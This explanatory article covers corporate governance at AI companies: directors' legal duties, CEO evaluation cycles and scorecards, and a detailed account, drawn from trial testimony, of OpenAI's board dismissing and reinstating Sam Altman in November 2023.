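# How boards of AI companies set expectations for a chief executive, give feedback and decide on removal

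## What a board does and how it supervises a chief executive

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for overseeing an organisation. It appoints the chief executive, who runs the organisation day to day, and it must decide what that person should achieve, how well they are doing and whether they should stay. At a company developing AI, these decisions affect much more than the company's finances, because the chief executive has a large say in how fast it builds more powerful models, how thoroughly it tests them and when it releases them.

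The subject became prominent after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, abruptly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within four days, a revolt by employees and pressure from investors had brought him back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

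### Overseeing without managing

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, like most large American companies. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions allow directors either to manage a company themselves or to have other people manage it "under the direction of" the board. Boards of all sizeable companies do the latter. Directors usually have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year, so they choose officers to manage the company and then supervise them. A board that made the operating decisions itself would also have to evaluate its own work.

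A weakness of this arrangement is that directors learn most of what they know about a company from its managers, so the chief executive is often the main source of evidence about his or her own work. The statute allows for this reliance by fully protecting directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. Several ordinary features of boards help reduce the dependence.

The chair is the director who leads the board, sets its agenda and runs its meetings. At many American companies, the chief executive is also the chair. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose corporate governance principles serve as an international standard, regards separating the two jobs as good practice because it helps the board reach decisions independently of management. Separation doesn't guarantee that independence, however. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document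 it filed before selling shares to the public, lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as chair, but she is also the company's president and so a senior manager.

An independent director is a board member who is not an employee and has no material tie to the company or its managers. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most companies listed there to have a majority of independent directors. A director does not qualify if they worked for the company in the past three years or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period, not counting directors' fees and pensions. The board must also look at the director's other relationships, including charitable and family ones, and conclude that none is material.

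Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of directors to whom the full board delegates a subject. The compensation committee matters most for supervising a chief executive. NYSE rules require most listed companies to have one made up entirely of independent directors, which must approve the goals that bear on the chief executive's pay and evaluate the chief executive against them. "Controlled companies", where one person, group or firm holds more than half the votes for directors, are exempt. They need neither a majority of independent directors on the board nor a compensation committee, so the evaluation requirement doesn't apply at many of the companies where a founder is hardest to challenge.

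An executive session is a part of a board meeting held without the chief executive or other managers. Directors use it to say things they would not say in front of the person they are discussing. NACD's *Executive Sessions* (2024), a primer from an American association of company directors, gives the minimum as one a year for companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange and two for those on Nasdaq. Both minimums are very low, and if a board holds these sessions only when something has gone wrong, a chief executive who hears of an unplanned one will guess what it is about.

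### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe two basic legal duties. The duty of care requires them to be informed and to think before deciding. According to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its company law, directors need only the information that is material to the decision, but they should read what managers give them critically and "not accept it blindly". The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own. It rules out self-dealing, forbids directors from having the company break the law to make money, and requires them to make a good-faith effort to monitor whether senior managers comply with the law.

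Courts generally enforce the duty of care only in cases of gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A company's charter can also free its directors from paying damages for breaches of care, though not of loyalty. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflicting interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. The State of Delaware counts hiring and firing executives among the decisions the rule covers. A board that dismisses its chief executive after proper deliberation therefore has little to fear from a judge. If it hesitates, it is probably worried about what staff, investors or customers might do next.

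Whose interests the directors must serve depends on the organisation's legal form.

In an ordinary company, directors broadly serve the stockholders' interests. They have wide discretion over how to pursue profit, and people still argue about how far they may favour customers or the public along the way. Anthropic, in an explanation of its own governance, focuses instead on who has power over directors. In such a company, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Even if directors are allowed to weigh other interests, those who answer only to stockholders will tend to put stockholders' money first and judge a chief executive the same way.

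A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation (the founding document, often called the charter). Under these provisions, directors have no duty to members of the public who would gain from that benefit, and only stockholders can sue over the balance. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

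No court had ruled on what these directors owe until July 2026. The case, which Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) describe in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, concerned a financing that would raise two investors' holding from about 25% of a company to nearly 85%. Other stockholders argued that the directors had failed to test the market for a better deal. The court dismissed the claims. In an ordinary company, directors selling control must seek the best value for stockholders; here, the court held, their task was to balance all three interests. It also applied a safe harbour in the statute, which protects a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Simmerman and colleagues, who advise companies, welcome the flexibility this gives boards. (Simmerman also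 helped design Anthropic's governance.)

The ruling was about a financing, but the safe harbour covers any decision that involves the balance. An informed board with nothing personal to gain would seem to be well protected legally if it dismissed a commercially successful chief executive over safety, but nearly as well protected if it kept one who was careless about safety. Anthropic had drawn a similar conclusion years before the ruling, that the corporate form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public for doing so. It therefore added a trust with the power to choose some of the directors.

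A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors owe duties of care and loyalty, as other directors do, and must also keep the organisation to its mission. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Guide for Charity Board Members* calls this the duty of obedience, which means following the governing documents and carrying out the mission. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *3 Legal Duties That CEOs and Board Members Must Know* notes that most states define only care and loyalty, though a breach of one duty nearly always involves the others. The label hardly matters for supervising a chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that it is appropriate to dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers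 were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the courtroom, but his view on this point is conventional.

A nonprofit has no stockholders to complain, so the state enforces the board's duties. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A nonprofit now controls the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business.

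### The yearly cycle

Whatever the legal form, supervision works best as a routine. A textbook hosted by Saylor Academy, drawing on work by Rivero and Nadler from 2003, ties the evaluation of a chief executive to the company's planning calendar. With the succession planning that the OECD assigns to boards, the cycle runs as follows:

1. **Agree expectations.** Before the year starts, the chief executive and a board committee draft written statements of what the chief executive must achieve and how they must act. The full board approves them.
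2. **Gather information.** Directors follow progress through the year, with a formal review at about six months, when they can also change targets that events have overtaken.
3. **Judge.** At the end of the year the chief executive submits a self-assessment, each director gives a view, and the board discusses the result in executive session.
4. **Give feedback.** The board tells the chief executive what it concluded and what should change.
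5. **Adjust pay and plans.** The compensation committee sets the performance-related part of pay, and the findings feed into next year's expectations.
6. **Prepare succession.** The board keeps an up-to-date view of who could take over, both in an emergency and in the longer run.

A board will find it hard to remove a chief executive if nobody is ready to take over, and the chief executive will know this. But succession planning is easy to neglect while things are going well.

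Most boards evaluate their chief executive. In a 2007 survey by the recruiting firm Spencer Stuart, which the textbook cites, 91% of directors said their board did so once a year and the rest said more often. The figures are old and don't measure the quality of the evaluations. According to the textbook, boards short of time often review the past year, set pay and fix new targets in a single meeting, without discussing the chief executive's behaviour. The board then relies on the pay review to set goals, so the goals become short-term financial ones, and the chief executive hears much more about what to achieve than about how to act.

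### What a safety mandate adds

That omission is more serious at a company with a safety mandate, meaning a duty, written into its charter, structure or public commitments, to put safe development ahead of or alongside profit. Every company has to obey existing safety laws, and the duty of loyalty already covers that. A mandate matters where the law sets no rule, which is still often the case for advanced AI.

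Requiring a board to put a mission ahead of other interests is quite different from requiring it to weigh the mission alongside them. Anthropic's charter defines its public benefit as responsibly building and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors balance this against the other two interests. In October 2025, OpenAI accepted a stricter rule as a condition for the Delaware attorney general not to oppose its restructuring. On safety and security questions, directors of its for-profit company must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a parallel agreement, records that the rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the directors cannot drop it just by voting among themselves.

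Under either version, a chief executive can succeed commercially and still fail the mandate, or fulfill the mandate and miss a sales target. A board that looks only at financial results will misjudge both cases. Suppose a chief executive cuts short the tests for dangerous capabilities, gets a model to market ahead of a rival and doubles revenue. That is an excellent year by an ordinary company's measures, but it fails the mandate. A chief executive who holds the model back for another two months of testing may miss the sales target and still have done exactly what the charter requires.

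A board can't reliably judge how a chief executive handles risk by waiting to see whether harm follows. A reckless release that happens to go well looks the same in the accounts as a careful one. Revenue comes in every quarter, while a serious accident may be unlikely in any given year and may mostly hurt people outside the company. Anthropic makes a similar point in explaining why it went beyond the standard corporate form, arguing that the general public has no contract with an AI developer and so can't charge it for the risks it imposes.

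So the board has to judge conduct. At the Musk trial, Schizer was asked to assume that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was needed. Musk's side alleged this, and Schizer was not there to say whether it was true. Schizer said that if it was, a board could not accept the conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyers objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. The reply was that judging a nonprofit board's responsibilities didn't require such knowledge. That seems partly right, because a director needs no technical training to see that a required review did not happen, but may need it to judge whether a review was any good.

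The usual tests of independence are of limited help here because they measure ties to management. Under NYSE rules, a director with a large shareholding can still count as independent, and Delaware's public benefit statute says that owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing stockholders' interests against the public benefit. A director can therefore have no ties to the chief executive and still stand to gain a great deal from an early release. OpenAI's restructuring terms address part of this problem by requiring at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of its safety committee, to stay off the for-profit company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, is now one of the directors who sit only on that board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026),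 he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

That committee can halt a release, but under OpenAI's safety framework the chief executive or a designee ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

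## OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled all of OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiary that sold ChatGPT, and a majority of the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive. Investors had no vote, not even Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in total. OpenAI's safety rules for directors came later, in 2025.

Most of the detailed evidence about how the directors used that power comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought in 2024 and lost in May 2026. The main participants testified under oath, either at the trial in Oakland, California, or in depositions, which are interviews that lawyers conduct before a trial. Other parts of the story come from a podcast interview, newspaper reporting or OpenAI's own statements, and deserve somewhat less weight.

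### The directors and their complaints

The board had six members. Three of them ran the company: Altman, Greg Brockman, who was its president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the website Quora, Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.

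Three directors had left earlier in 2023 and nobody had replaced them, so the outside directors needed only one executive's vote to remove Altman. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He gave a similar account at the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

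Toner testified by video that no single incident decided the matter. The directors talked about "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to their oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley's deposition was similar, and added that senior managers were bringing their own concerns to the board. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, and were hearing that others at OpenAI had started to copy his dishonesty. This distrust was a serious problem for a part-time board whose main source of information about the company was Altman, as Toner said in a 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*.

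The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said on the podcast that the directors learned about it on Twitter, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She repeated the claim under oath and said that she was used to the board not being told things, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but she and Toner agree on this point.

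OpenAI released ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and few people there expected it to become a huge commercial product. Taken alone, the omission might have looked like haste to a board that otherwise trusted its chief executive.

Toner's second example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. She said on the podcast that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, Silicon UK reported, although he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. This, too, is an accusation of withholding information rather than of lying. It is relevant to whether the board was as independent as OpenAI claimed and whether the other directors could spot conflicts of interest. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about deals between OpenAI and companies Altman had invested in. Altman answered that he had fully disclosed his conflicts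 and had stayed out of decisions where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

The complaints about safety reviews are more serious because they allege false statements. The Deployment Safety Board, a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft staff separate from the board of directors, was supposed to review models before release. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions".

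Keach Hagey reported one such occasion in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. She wrote that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety panel had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, but that Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. When OpenAI's lawyer read Sutskever two other passages from the article, he confirmed under oath that he had been waiting for the board to change, but denied that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer the dismissal.

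The other occasion involved GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman told her the company's lawyers did not think the model needed to go through the safety panel. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and found that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she sent the model through the panel anyway.

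David Schizer criticized the GPT-4 Turbo release on the assumption that there had been no safety review. If Murati is right, the review took place, and the remaining complaint is that Altman misinformed a senior colleague about whether it was necessary. That is still a serious accusation at a company with a safety mandate, but it is about his honesty and doesn't show that OpenAI released an untested model.

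Toner did not think very highly of the reviews themselves either. According to Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial live for The Verge, Toner said the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy because there was no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe. The directors could at least expect to be told accurately which of these crude tests had been done.

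The last dispute before the dismissal was about Toner, who published a paper in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and compared it unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. She said on the podcast that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. In her deposition she spoke more generally of his "manipulation" of board processes.

Sutskever's testimony partly supports Toner's accusation. He said that he had discussed with Altman whether to remove her and had, at least at one point, supported it. One reason he gave, unrelated to any lie, was that he thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. If the accusation is true, it is probably the most serious of all, because Altman would have been using false statements to choose his own supervisors. The sworn evidence establishes an effort to remove her, but not that Altman lied as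 part of it.

### Sutskever's memo

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever told Toner he was worried about Altman, and Murati also spoke to the outside directors. By Toner's account, these conversations greatly added to the board's existing doubts. She said on the podcast that both executives described a toxic atmosphere, told the directors that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks), and did not believe he would change.

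The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who wanted to know if he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. He told the lawyers that he believed the accusations at the time and thought dismissal was the appropriate response. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

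He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, using a form of disappearing email, because he feared leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman found out about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever described his method as painting a picture out of many small pieces of evidence. This is a reasonable way to document a pattern, since any one incident may have an innocent explanation. But the evidence needs to be reliable and should come from more than one source. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included private messages between Altman and Brockman and her own written feedback to Altman.

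OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever what he had done to check the memo. He had written in it that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. In 2024 Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, denied that it had fired Altman and said that it had asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. A call to Graham before the vote would have revealed his account.

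The GPT-4 Turbo accusation had the same weakness. Sutskever had not talked to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. In the memo, he suggested several people the directors might want to interview, but he knew of no discussion about interviewing them. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him, and that he had fully believed Murati.

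Some of the memo was first-hand. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever regarded this as lying. Eddy's questions suggested that OpenAI's side did not, and a manager might do it to please both people. Another complaint was essentially about indecision. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions.

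Besides the memo, the directors relied on their own conversations with Murati, which Toner testified were a significant factor in the decision. Murati had seen much of the conduct first-hand. Her testimony in 2026 was broadly consistent with what Sutskever had written. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, when a lawyer asked whether she had found Altman candid and truthful by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always". She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other.

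Much of the memo may well have been accurate. But its dozens of screenshots came from one colleague, which made them closer to one witness than to dozens, and the board went ahead without hearing from most of the others. Sutskever himself said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He criticised his method but did not retract the accusation. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no.

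He was equally blunt about the board's process, which he said was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced in board matters. He was answering a lawyer whose client wanted the process to look bad, and he had been one of the inexperienced directors. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for a year, and Toner said that the directors had discussed it for more than a month, so they had plenty of time to decide. "Rushed" seems to describe their failure to check the evidence, hear Altman's side and prepare for the reaction.

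### What the board had told Altman

A board following the yearly cycle would have had written expectations, at least one formal evaluation and some record of what it had asked the chief executive to change. None of these appears in the released pages of Sutskever's deposition, press accounts of the trial testimony or OpenAI's summary of its later investigation. There is also no sign that the board warned Altman that his job was at risk.

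This absence of evidence doesn't settle whether the board ever gave Altman a proper review. The trial was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, and Musk's lawyers had little to gain by asking about reviews because they wanted to show that Altman had deceived the board. OpenAI's lawyers did have a reason to expose a poor process, and they asked Sutskever about it at some length. Some minutes or letters may still be private.

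The evidence suggests that the board did not warn Altman. The law firm that investigated the dismissal found that the directors gave him no opportunity to address their concerns. Toner said on the podcast that they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plans, so they told almost nobody apart from their lawyers. Sutskever had the same fear. This all but rules out a warning in the final weeks, though it doesn't explain why the board had not given one a year earlier.

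Altman knew about some of the criticism. Murati had given him a written list of complaints about his management in September 2022. Zilis testified that she had raised concerns about him internally in "a couple of instances", and the directors' unhappiness over the ChatGPT launch probably reached him in some form. Toner said that the directors had been trying to improve how the board got its information. None of this amounts to the board telling him which conduct had to stop and by when.

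### From the vote to the reinstatement

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Hayden Field reported the signing in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (The Verge, May 2026). The board announced the decision the next day. It also removed Brockman as a director, though it wanted him to stay at the company. In its public statement, the board said Altman had lacked candour but gave no examples.

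The directors had misjudged what would follow. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. McCauley said the directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Her account is good evidence of what the board was hearing, though it is second-hand about the calls themselves.

The plan also depended heavily on Murati, who did not act as the directors had expected. Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" after the dismissal and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had helped bring it about. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see how the wind would blow and did not realise "that she was the wind". Murati says she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that OpenAI was "at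 catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Both versions can be true. Murati had given the directors evidence of bad management, and they had taken it as grounds for dismissal, apparently without checking that she agreed. They then asked her to defend the decision to hundreds of colleagues, though they had not published their reasons.

Over the weekend the board met OpenAI's executives, who said the company would collapse if Altman did not return and that this would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were definitely not among them. In principle, a nonprofit board that exists to make AI benefit humanity may have to consider closing its own company, but this was a very bad time to say so to the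 people who worked there.

Sutskever testified that on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the next day, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He wasn't sure which side made the first approach. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about the proposal. Anthropic expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever strongly opposed the merger, but he recalled the other directors, especially Toner, as "a lot more supportive".

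Meanwhile Altman was negotiating to return. Trial exhibits include 78 text messages that he and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. D'Angelo was trying to find a board that everyone would accept, and Altman wrote that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected a proposed line-up. At about 2.30 on Monday morning Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. Murati replied, "Directionally very bad." She told him that the directors had explained their reasons to her and were convinced that he could not be chief executive. She also said that they wanted a replacement in place that night and that she would not be the one taking over.

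The board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. It also issued a second, slightly more specific statement, saying that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name to a statement, apparently this one.

On Monday 20 November OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary that Altman and Brockman would lead. More than 750 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed. Murati signed first. Sutskever, the only executive who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. He testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The signatories objected largely to the process, accusing the directors of jeopardising OpenAI's work by the way they had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman.

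The two sides agreed on 21 November that Altman would return as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman testified that he had not wanted to come back at first. When he did agree, one of his main conditions was replacing the old board with one that was "stable" and "would work with me". He therefore helped to choose who would supervise him, including the people who would decide whether his dismissal had been justified.

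### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI has published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024, so outsiders can't see which accusations the lawyers examined or what evidence they found for each.

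According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, gave important outsiders no advance notice, did not carry out a full inquiry and did not let Altman respond. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. All of these findings are consistent with Sutskever's testimony a year and a half later.

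WilmerHale's findings are more favourable to the old board than OpenAI's announcement suggested. The firm concluded that the board's statement of 17 November, including the phrase about candour, accurately described its reasons. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

That is a very limited conclusion, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, and much of what a board decides about a chief executive concerns conduct of that kind. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied to the directors, which was the central question. It describes a "breakdown in trust" without assigning responsibility for it.

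After the review, Taylor, Summers and the rest of the board expressed full confidence in Altman and reinstated him as a director. They also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Several of these measures address the former directors' complaints, particularly about undisclosed interests and executives who were afraid to speak up.

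According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or from concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. This seems to contradict Toner, who complained about inaccurate accounts of safety reviews.

The two can be reconciled fairly easily. The directors believed that the chief executive was an unreliable source about the procedures for preventing the release of a dangerous model, but they do not appear to have believed that OpenAI was about to release one. A reviewer could reasonably call this a problem of trust instead of safety. But trust and safety are difficult to separate for a board whose job was to keep AI development safe, because directors can't supervise safety reviews if they can't rely on what they hear about them.

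### How the participants explain it

Toner and McCauley argued publicly in May 2024 that OpenAI's experience showed AI companies could not govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that, according to WilmerHale, no safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman (quoted in Channel Futures, *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*). They added that they had found Altman forthcoming.

Taylor and Summers's reply doesn't really answer the accusation. Toner and McCauley had not claimed that a safety emergency forced them to act, and their evidence concerned the years before Taylor and Summers joined the board. A chief executive who has just been dismissed and reinstated has every reason to be open with the next board. Taylor and Summers were well placed to judge whether Altman should stay in the job, but they had no first-hand knowledge of how he had treated the previous board.

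Altman denies that he was dishonest. At the trial, Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as former colleagues who had testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived people. Altman said that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury. He would not accept that the board had dismissed him for lying, and attributed the events to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

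The imbalance of four sworn accounts against one is significant, but the four aren't fully independent. Murati was the source for much of what Sutskever wrote, and both influenced the outside directors. Toner and McCauley also have a reason to defend their decision to dismiss Altman. Murati and Sutskever have since founded AI companies, but Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI, which has increased in value since he left. He also believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. If anything, these ties gave him a reason to criticize the company less.

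Murati testified that Altman was at times deceptive and told different people opposite things, but she wanted him to stay. She described her concerns as "completely management related", saying she had a hard job to do and wanted him to lead clearly without undermining her. An executive who sees a chief executive's dishonesty as a management problem will want it corrected. The directors could agree with Murati on nearly every fact and still want to dismiss him, because they thought his dishonesty prevented them from doing their job at all.

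Nadella headed Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI but had no say in the decision. He said publicly that week that the directors had not told him of anything specific that Altman had done wrong. He backed Altman throughout and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. His actions are good evidence of how a major partner responds to an unexplained dismissal, but not of Altman's honesty with the board, since Nadella had not witnessed their dealings.

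### What the trial decided

The verdict on 18 May 2026 did not settle any of this, because the nine-person jury found, after about two hours, that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. The jury's role was advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case. She said there was substantial evidence for the finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). PBS (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal.

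Musk claimed that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly. The jurors never ruled on the merits because the claims came too late, as Gulf News notes in *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026). Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, but on the ground that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. The 2023 dismissal came up mainly as evidence about Altman's credibility. Even if Musk had won, there would not necessarily have been a ruling on whether Altman had lied to his directors or whether they had been right to dismiss him.

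## Writing down what a chief executive is expected to do

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman over his conduct towards them, but nothing made public so far shows that they had told him in writing what conduct they expected. Written expectations would have given both sides a standard to judge his conduct against, though they would not have settled who was telling the truth. If Altman had agreed at the start of 2022 to tell every director before any public release, the launch of ChatGPT that November would have been a clear breach, and the board could have raised it with him within days.

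A scorecard lists everything a board expects of the chief executive, with a measure and usually a weight for each item. Directors need to agree on it in advance because a board that picks its standards after seeing the results can make almost any year look good or bad.

### From first draft to approved scorecard

The Saylor Academy textbook recommends that the chief executive and the compensation committee turn the company's strategic plan into a list of personal targets for the chief executive, with a way of measuring each. Five to ten headings is about right. With fewer, short-term financial targets dominate, and a much longer list is unworkable. A chief executive who also chairs the board needs separate objectives as chair.

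The chief executive has an advantage when the board sets targets, because he or she knows better than any outside director which ones are easy. According to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, the company based its revenue and operating income targets on its internal operating budget. Managers normally prepare a budget, so a target taken from one partly reflects what they think they can deliver. Microsoft's compensation committee tries to correct for this by studying past results, along with better and worse scenarios, before it sets the minimum and maximum levels. It also uses a pay consultant who does no other work for the company.

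It is better to involve the chief executive in the drafting than to leave them out. According to Rivero and Nadler, the chief executive's attitude largely decides whether an evaluation is useful or just a formality, and introducing the process without notice gives the wrong impression. A sensible committee therefore sends the chief executive its draft and asks them to say in writing which targets are unrealistic and which measures depend on things outside their control. The committee answers each objection, and the full board sees the exchange before it approves the final text. This makes it harder for the chief executive to claim later that a standard was unclear or impossible to meet.

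Approval by the full board also shows whether the directors agree. *The CEO Scorecard* (Larcker, Seru and Morfit, January 2025) describes the experience of ValueAct, an investment firm whose representatives had taken part in 28 changes of chief executive. Boards often had no shared view of the company's strategy, so they wrote down qualities such as "vision" that every director could accept. At one company, one group of directors wanted to promote an insider quickly and another backed the sitting chief executive. The board ended the deadlock by writing down five objectives and comparing candidates against them. It chose an outsider whom neither group had proposed.

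Morfit is ValueAct's co-chief executive, so he is partly describing his own firm's successes, and the cases concern choosing a chief executive rather than supervising one. Still, directors who have never discussed what they mean by candour will probably not learn that they disagree until they are in a dispute about it.

Changing targets at the mid-year review is useful but easy to abuse, because a target that is likely to be missed can simply be lowered. To guard against this, the board can keep the original wording and add a dated amendment that gives the new wording, the reason, who asked for the change and who approved it. The year-end review can then show the result against both versions. If directors become worried about something the scorecard doesn't cover, they can add an expectation that applies from that date, which is fairer than marking the chief executive down at year end for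 failing to meet an unwritten one.

### Results, conduct and reserved matters

Results include revenue, profit, staff turnover or the launch of a product by a certain date. They suit a sliding scale, because missing a target by 1% is very different from missing it by 30%. Competitors, customers and the wider economy also affect results, so they are imperfect evidence of a chief executive's performance.

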